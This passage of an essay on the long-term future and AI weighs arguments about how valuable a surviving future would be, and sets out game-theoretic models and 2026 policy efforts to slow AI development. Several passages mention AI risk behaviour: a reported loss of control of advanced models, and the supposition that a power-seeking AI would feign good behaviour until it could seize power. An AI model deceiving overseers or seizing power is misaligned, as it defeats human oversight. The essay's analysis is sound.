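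Forethought argues that there is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would accept, though it doesn't claim to know the right answers.

### How one flaw can sink the total

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be a product of several factors. If five factors each score 0.9 out of 1, the product is 0.59, which would be a mostly great future. If one factor falls to 0.1 while the others stay at 0.9, the product falls to 0.07, even though the average score is still 0.74.

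Their toy model multiplies five random factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. One that beats 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. If that future is the benchmark for what was possible, the average future achieves about 6.5% of it, and more than half achieve less than 2%.

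These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If all five factors rose and fell together, because a wise society tends to get everything right, the average future would be about 17% as good as the best one. If the factors added up instead of multiplying, it would be about half as good.

Multiplying makes obvious sense for some factors, such as the number of lives and how good each one is, but it is less convincing for others. A happy, free and very uniform civilisation has lost something, but it is hard to believe it has lost nearly everything. Forethought offers the comparison of a person whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggests that this person's wellbeing may be closer to the average than to the best. That seems right, but an average life is worth far more than 7% of an excellent one, so the comparison supports a much milder penalty than the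 one in the model.

### Why most moral theories turn out demanding

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best possible by its standards, and "fussy" if very few do. They argue that nearly every plausible view is fussy.

On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how much value a future can have. The most plausible unbounded view is linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. A mostly great future then has to use most of the galaxies within reach in nearly the best way. Forethought expects the best uses to be far better than typical ones, just as a few books sell vastly more copies than most. Its evidence is rather thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but we can infer little from that about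 what minds very unlike ours could feel.

On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling. If that ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, a great future is in practice as hard to reach as it is on a linear view. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

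The ceiling could instead apply only to what humanity adds, and be low enough for common-sense utopia to come near it. The result then depends on how good and bad things combine. Take a simple curve on which g solar systems full of good lives are worth g/(g + 1), so that one such system gets halfway to the ceiling. With b systems full of suffering, there are two natural ways to calculate the total:

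separately: g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1)

jointly: (g − b)/(g − b + 1)

Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach with good lives, except for ten systems full of suffering. If we value goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.91, so those ten systems reduce the value of the whole future to about 0.09. If we value them jointly, the future is worth almost 1.

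The joint method with a low ceiling is therefore easygoing, but Forethought considers it implausible. If happy galaxies exactly balanced a million galaxies of suffering, adding a single happy solar system would lift the total from no better than extinction to mostly great. If there is also no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future could make extinction preferable to survival.

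These are real problems, but linear views have strange implications too. On a linear view, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia within our solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical. If absurd results are a reason to reject the easygoing view, they are also a reason to doubt the linear one. The formal argument also covers only views that rank every possible outcome and gamble, and many people's values don't provide such a ranking.

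Someone unsure which view is right could average the values the views assign to a future. In Forethought's example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. With equal weights the average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia counts as mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this method assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the method would then have had to cut the unbounded view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. This is a strong objection to this average, but Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that other plausible methods disagree about which futures are worth gambling on. The fussy conclusion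 is therefore less secure than the argument about individual theories makes it look.

### Would people come to aim at the good?

An outcome that would be rare by chance can become likely if enough people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers wanted to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might reach a near-best future in the same way.

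The most hopeful possibility is that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts thought that even a world dictator would probably do this under good conditions. It would require an unusual motive, the desire to do whatever turns out to be best. Someone who gives to the poor because he cares about them lacks this motive if he would keep giving after learning that something else did more good.

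People already agree that health, freedom and prosperity are good, but these help with almost any goal, and the agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking: two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

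Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. Modern values look like an improvement partly because we judge them by those same values. Real improvements often came about because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

The paper's main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, careful reasoners might discover them, but the truth might be so alien or demanding that people ignored it. Many people already believe they should give more to charity and don't. If there are no such facts, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same answer. To converge, even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. This is a convincing argument against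 expecting everyone to converge exactly, but how much value a near miss would lose depends again on how fussy the right view is.

Great wealth could help by leaving people with more money than they could spend on themselves, but billionaires so far seem to give away little of it. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some people might also want galaxies just to own them, or to build more shrines to themselves than their rivals have.

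Self-interest alone has made the world far richer without anyone planning it. But it gives people little reason to create happy lives that bring them no benefit, and it could give them a reason to create miserable digital servants.

### Could people trade their way there?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future. A minority would need to hold the right view and bargain with everyone else. For example, if 99% of people wanted a common-sense utopia near home and 1% wanted to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other 20 billion galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

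Some groups could even share the same resources. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise. But two groups who each want to devote the universe to worshipping their own god have little to offer each other.

Trade helps least when many groups want every galaxy for different purposes. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people whose desires grow in step with their resources. If resources were divided equally among those people, the altruists all held the correct view, and no useful bargain were possible, the future would achieve about 1% of its potential.

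Threats could make bargaining harmful. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to torture animals unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses. On views where suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Superintelligent AI might help honest traders by enforcing contracts that nobody could break, but the authors doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They say they have not studied the problem closely.

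Trade also requires that people with the correct view take part. If power belongs to a small group, perhaps none of its members will hold that view. A majority could ban whatever a minority valued most, and early decisions could rule out the best futures before anyone had time to bargain.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the value of the future given survival at less than 1%. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after closer analysis.

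### More philosophy than there is time for

The transition could force people to answer many of these questions within years, although philosophers have argued about some of them for centuries. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, raised this worry in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019). He compared several ways humanity might cope, from learning far more philosophy before developing AI further to building an AI that could solve philosophical problems, and found none of them easy.

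More recently, Dai argues in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies* that people may need to solve all of several problems correctly to reach a near-optimal future. Treating AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness, and protecting people from AI persuasion may depend on "metaphilosophy", the study of how to answer philosophical questions correctly. He thinks at least one of the problems will probably remain unsolved unless AI development pauses for decades.

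One respondent questioned Dai's assumption that each problem must be solved or reduced to an acceptable level, and suggested asking how much each improvement would add to the expected value of the future. This is a good correction if partly solving a problem preserves part of the value. For example, a society that treated digital minds fairly well would surely be better than one that tortured them. Dai's argument is strongest if the future's value is a product of factors.

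One hope is that AI will do the philosophy. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works on AI safety, imagines obedient AI assistants that set out every position on a question, the serious objections to each, the replies, and the objections to those replies. Human philosophers can spend whole careers on a small part of this work, and they make mistakes that others have to find. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog thinks it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AI will be able to do good philosophy.

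Dai answers that such a map would grow exponentially, and that someone would have to judge which parts were worth exploring. Philosophers who have read the same books on a problem still reach opposite conclusions, so more reading might not settle anything. Most people also disagree about which arguments are good, and Dai thinks moral views are partly a way of competing for status, which people are reluctant to admit.

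Training may leave AI worse at philosophy than at other subjects. A participant in the April 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued that developers can train AI quickly on mathematics and code because they can check the answers, but they can't do this for philosophy. AI could then speed up technology much more than wisdom, or produce persuasive nonsense that slowed philosophy down. Another participant replied that philosophy needs only thought, whereas scientists have to wait for experiments, and that AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy so far.

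Both points could be true. Fast thinking helps only if it is good, and that is hard to judge when the reasoner is cleverer than the judge. A Forethought podcast discusses the related danger that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in a mediocre future.

Even a perfect AI philosopher would help only if people listened to it. People might ask it only how to pursue the values they already have, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Forethought compares explaining the conclusions of very long reflection to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. AI could correct many factual and logical mistakes, and probably settle some moral disputes that depend on them. But it could correct people's moral mistakes only if they were willing to change their minds and the decisions were still reversible.

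### Is a wonderful future really a failure?

Many people find it perverse to call common-sense utopia a near-total loss. Moorhouse himself sees a "missing mood" in this way of talking. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far, even though it sounds barren. A future can score low because of what humanity failed to gain, even if everyone in it has an excellent life.

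This answers the complaint about tone, but a deeper objection remains. The scores come from gambles, so they have no meaning apart from which gambles a person would accept. Someone who would refuse to swap a guarantee of common-sense utopia for a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction values that utopia at more than 0.9. To change this person's mind, Forethought has to show that the refusal is a mistake. Its best argument is that people can't intuitively grasp the difference between one solar system and billions of galaxies. That is plausible, but not decisive for someone who understands the numbers and still doesn't think bigger is better.

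Moorhouse accepts that a person can coherently think a great future is likely. They might trust society to discover what is truly valuable, or expect it to reflect on values much as they would. They might care mainly about their own part of the universe, as long as nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. Or they might want something that everyone else could provide using few resources. He thinks these positions are harder to defend than they first appear, though "not totally doomed".

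Another participant in the same discussion accepted that near-best futures are rare but questioned whether people should aim for one. If humanity will probably miss, it might do better to improve its institutions and settle for a very good future it can reliably reach. Aiming for perfection can also mean moving away from nearby improvements. Moorhouse replied that making great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and that even the option with the highest expected value need not be the right choice. He hopes both approaches lead to similar policies in practice. Preventing concentrated power, for example, helps with either.

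### How much depends on the 10%?

We can't determine from surveys or historical records how valuable the future would be if humanity survives. MacAskill's own estimate rose roughly tenfold because of new arguments, and different arguments could change it again. With the chance of survival fixed at 80%, changing this estimate has the following effect.

| Value given survival | Expected value of the future | Lost to low value (points) | Lost to non-survival (points) | Ratio |
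|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 79.2 | 0.2 | 396 |
| 10% | 8% | 72 | 2 | 36 |
| 50% | 40% | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 64% | 16 | 16 | 1 |

The claim that there is more to gain from improving the future than from securing it holds whenever value given survival is below 80%. But a forecast of how well things will go depends almost completely on the exact figure. The expected value rises eightyfold from the first row to the last, with no change in the risk of catastrophe.

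An average of 10% could also come from a one in ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine in ten chance of something worth almost nothing by comparison, so a typical surviving future need not be worth 10%.

Some futures could also be worse than extinction. Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left these out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them very unlikely. If a tenth of surviving futures were worth −50% and the rest averaged 10%, the average across all surviving futures would fall to 4%. MacAskill tentatively thinks suffering should count for four to ten times as much as happiness, so the share of surviving futures with vast suffering could affect the estimate more than how close the good ones come to the best possible.

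## Would companies and governments act together in time?

Almost every danger described so far would be easier to manage if the leading AI developers moved more slowly. But a company or country that slows down alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. Much therefore depends on the collective response, meaning what companies, governments and the public do together to reduce AI risks, including slowing down.

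### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between holding back and racing. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so both prefer mutual restraint to a race. But A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

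In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

**Verification** can change the result. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and each can return to racing as soon as it catches the other cheating, so that both end up with 1. If the chance of catching a cheat is p, the cheat can expect

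p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3 whenever p is above one third, so even fairly poor inspections would make cheating unattractive. But if winning alone were worth 20 instead of 4, inspectors would need to catch about 90% of cheats. Inspections have to be better when the prize is bigger, and many people think the first superintelligence would be an enormous prize.

**Repeated play** works in a similar way. If A and B face the same choice repeatedly, a side that cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later round, because the other side stops cooperating. With these payoffs, cheating brings no net gain as long as there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. The threat of losing cooperation fails if a single victory settles the contest, because the loser cannot retaliate. A runaway lead of the kind MacAskill describes would be such a victory.

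**A shared fear of disaster** changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose that if either side races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with −10. The expected payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| A races | 2.6, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

Now neither side wants to be the only one racing, because 2.6 is less than 3. But if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back.

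An agreement also requires both sides to fear disaster. With these numbers, a side would again be tempted to race alone if it put the chance of disaster below about 7%. A government that put it at 1% would race, and a rival that put it at 10% would expect this and race too. One sceptical side can therefore be enough to prevent an agreement, however worried the other is.

### More rivals and better information

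In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's level of safety.

In the simplest case to calculate, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which is the most it can keep without being overtaken. That lead averages 1/(n + 1).

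| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows who is ahead | Chance of disaster if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Extra rivals make the race more dangerous here. So does knowing who is ahead, because a team that knows its lead is narrow has a strong reason to skimp on safety. This is surprising, since people usually hope that openness will make a race safer.

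The teams in the model can't make agreements, so this doesn't undermine the case for verifying them. It does suggest that inspectors should confirm that a company is keeping its promises without revealing how advanced its AI is. That would be difficult, since a test for dangerous abilities also shows how capable an AI is. The model also leaves out the possibility that a frightened public or government will step in and change the rules.

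### Ozone, nuclear weapons and Covid-19

Governments have faced similar problems before, with very different results.

| Case | Visibility of the harm | Cost of acting | Ease of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Clear in measurements before many people were hurt | Fairly low | Good, since air samples reveal emissions |
| Nuclear weapons | Obvious after Hiroshima | High, but countries could keep a deterrent | Good for missiles and large tests, poor for hidden warheads |
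| Covid-19 | Obvious within weeks | Enormous | Good for lockdowns, poor for early reports of outbreaks |
| AI | Partial, since incidents so far are tiny next to the feared disaster | High | Good for large data centres, poor for what they run |

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging of these. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had confirmed what caused the hole, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

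Few companies made the gases, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When someone began making one of the banned gases again, monitoring stations detected the rise in emissions. Scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Nuclear arms control took much longer. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The first important limit on testing came only in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The world's stock of warheads later fell from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000 today. This shows that rivals who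 distrust each other can agree to limits, though these rivals first spent decades at risk of a catastrophic war.

Without inspections, a country can join a treaty and secretly break it. The Soviet Union did this with the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, building an enormous biological weapons programme after it joined.

During Covid-19, governments acted faster and at greater cost than almost anyone would have predicted. By early April 2020, about half of humanity was under orders or advice to stay at home, and scientists produced vaccines within a year. But although countries acted at the same time, they mostly didn't coordinate. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. About 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. Most governments also waited to act until the virus was already spreading among their own people.

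As with ozone, only a few companies would need to agree. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors could find them more easily than a hidden warhead. But inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre was being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more powerful AI.

Governments see AI as a source of military power, so what they would give up by acting is closer to the nuclear case. AI is also a source of wealth. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), although OpenAI said it would not list in 2026 while it continued its safety work. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies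 and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

Covid-19 is the most worrying comparison for timing. A virus whose cases double every few days is easiest to contain while it still seems harmless. AI that speeds up its own development could likewise leave very little time between the first obvious harm and the point where nobody can stop it.

### Do forecasters underrate how people react?

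The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters often imagine people walking into a disaster without trying to avoid it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Y2K computer bug. He thinks each case could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it. A warning can turn out to be false because people believed it and took action.

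This is a useful correction to any argument that assumes companies and governments will carry on as they are. If AI systems began to cause serious harm, many people who now ignore the subject would demand action, and politicians would find it much easier to act.

But a list of disasters that people avoided can't show how often they avoid them. Christopher Clark called his history of the start of the First World War *The Sleepwalkers* because he thought Europe's leaders had failed to see what they were about to cause. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, and global emissions kept rising for decades. People seem to react best when the harm is close, visible and likely to affect them personally. Harm from AI could meet these conditions, but perhaps not until late.

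Events in 2026 support Schubert to some extent, because many people reacted before AI had caused anything like mass death. ABC News reports that AI leaders came to agree on a slowdown after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat to humanity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security experts. The survey's lead author said that developers had since lost control of advanced models in several incidents, and she expected that these would have changed the experts' answers had they happened earlier.

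Relying on a warning of this kind is still risky. An AI system that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to seize it, so the first unmistakable sign of danger might come too late to act on. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major American laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a major incident. If so, a safe outcome would require an incident bad enough to frighten people, mild enough to recover from, and early enough for new rules to make a difference.

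People may also draw the wrong lesson from frightening events. After meeting Chinese leaders in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Better American AI may help to stop such attacks, but if each country responds to an attack by building more powerful models, frightening events will speed up the race.

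People might also get used to repeated small failures and become less alarmed. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told ABC News that "we don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures".

### What has been done so far?

Most of the response up to December 2026 consisted of statements, voluntary promises and proposals. The main exceptions were laws in American states and the European Union, and limits on the technology China could get.

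| Step | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union rules for general-purpose AI models | From August 2025 | Binding |
| California and New York laws on the largest AI developers | Signed in late 2025 | Binding |
| US order on early government access to models | June 2026 | Voluntary for companies |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | None |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | Voluntary |
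| US–China agreement on a channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Diplomatic promise |
| Tighter US limits on China's access to AI chips | November 2026 | Binding |
| US–China agreement on humans in military decisions | November 2026 | Diplomatic promise |
| Three major bills in Congress | December 2026 | Not yet law |

The European rules require the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allow fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. California's law makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither limits how fast AI may improve. The chip limits can slow one country, but they are meant to keep the United States ahead.

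### What AI companies asked for, and what they did

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It did not call for a stop. Its signatories thought the world lacked the option of slowing down, and they wanted it to have that option.

Senior people at AI companies signed the statement, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Players need this common knowledge in the version of the game with a shared fear of disaster, because two frightened companies could still race if neither knew that the other was frightened.

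Many company leaders went further in September. Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, agreed that development should slow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said a few days earlier that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed. Huamani (2026) found in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

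ABC News lists, from easiest to hardest, several international agreements that Amodei described. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a "speed limit" on AI that develops better versions of itself.

He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make everyone much safer. The comparison works if both sides slow down equally. But a secret AI project that improved itself might turn a small violation into a decisive lead, whereas a few hidden missiles would not have multiplied on their own. A speed limit would therefore need better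 inspections than a cap on missiles did.

American competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked the government for an exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws before addressing safety.

Garekar reports that President Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Established companies might benefit from rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. But limits on the most advanced models would restrict them most, so self-interest explains the warnings at most in part. A better reason to doubt the companies is that they kept building, even though, as ABC News points out, they could in theory slow down at any time.

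Amodei and Altman both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

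This is the most concrete change the companies made, and it could supply some of the verification an agreement to slow down would need. An assessor inside a company could notice if the company was training a model it had promised not to train. But the access depends on the companies' consent, and assessors inside two American companies can't tell either of them what a Chinese rival is doing.

### Does the public want a slowdown?

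In a poll reported in the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 27% thought the speed of AI development was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

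About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A politician who promised to slow AI down could therefore gain support without having to persuade most voters that there is a problem.

It is less clear what voters would accept as a solution. They were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver in Minnesota told the pollsters' reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A government could respond to such worries with retraining or limits on automation in particular jobs, without restricting the development of superintelligence. Polls also don't measure what people would give up for a slowdown. They might be less willing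 to support one if it reduced the value of their pensions or delayed a medical treatment.

National security experts are also worried, at least in private. The Institute for Security and Technology asked them how high a risk of a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the risk was already at or above that limit. The institute noted that respondents strongly supported mandatory regulation in the anonymous survey, yet the same community had made few public calls for it. If many officials privately want rules but think few others do, a few of them speaking openly could change the debate quickly.

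### Will Washington pass a law?

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed it. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but complained about "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In the race game, restraint looks most foolish to a player who thinks, as he did, that the prize is large and the chance of disaster is close to zero.

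Trump's administration had already taken a fairly light approach. In June he signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for this voluntary review and the final one allows 30. According to The Washington Times (2026), the order explicitly forbids interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

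Although Trump opposed a slowdown, he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

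The promises had no deadlines until December, when the White House published some for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first review by board members. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the commitments limits the speed of development. Steps like these could still do a lot of good if making AI safe takes only modest effort.

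Congress moved more slowly than the White House but towards much stronger measures. In June, representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they and others introduced in July, would have required audits and incident reports from the largest developers. It was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

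Pressure grew in September, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pushed for a vote on their AI bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described this as a rare moment of agreement. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

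*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

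The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and would be the first American law to deal directly with the AI race. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Regulators could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

The bill's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, or around the end of 2028 if Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027. The bill is also still a discussion draft with a single Republican supporter. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

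The executive branch might act much faster than that. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write into law how the Trump administration already deals with new models, despite the wording of the June order. If they are right, companies were already seeking the government's consent though no law required it. An informal system like this can begin within weeks, but a president can drop it just as quickly or use it to favour particular companies.

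### Could the United States and China agree?

American companies and officials often give competition with China as the reason they can't slow down alone. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. After a September summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important.

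The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. If an AI system attacked a Chinese power grid by mistake, American officials could explain what had happened before China retaliated. The channel would do much less to slow the race, because each side could use it and still build more powerful models as fast as possible.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. Bessent said they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This covers many more decisions than the similar commitment Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which was about the use of nuclear weapons.

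Countries give up little by making this commitment, since few generals want a machine to start a war on its own. But it is extremely difficult to check, because foreign inspectors could not easily tell whether an officer had thought carefully about an AI system's recommendation or had approved it in two seconds. The commitment most resembles the ban on obviously dangerous uses, which Amodei considered the easiest to reach of the agreements he described.

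Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent in foreign data centres. Restricting chips may be compatible with seeking a joint limit on AI development. A country that is falling behind might have more reason to accept a limit, and the United States might be more willing to slow down if its lead were secure. But the restrictions could persuade China that any American proposal for restraint was an attempt to keep it behind.

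Export controls may also make verification harder in the long run. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips they could still legally buy because China was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. An inspector can count imported chips from sales records, but would need China's cooperation to count chips made in China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

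## What are the reasons to expect the transition to go well?

The transition may go well without much agreement among governments and companies, which have agreed on little so far. AI could prove fairly easy to manage, or it could change the world slowly enough for people to fix problems as they arise. Even Dario Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he believes "deeply in our ability to prevail". He thinks AI could bring enormous advances in biology, economic development and peace.

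### The record of earlier technology

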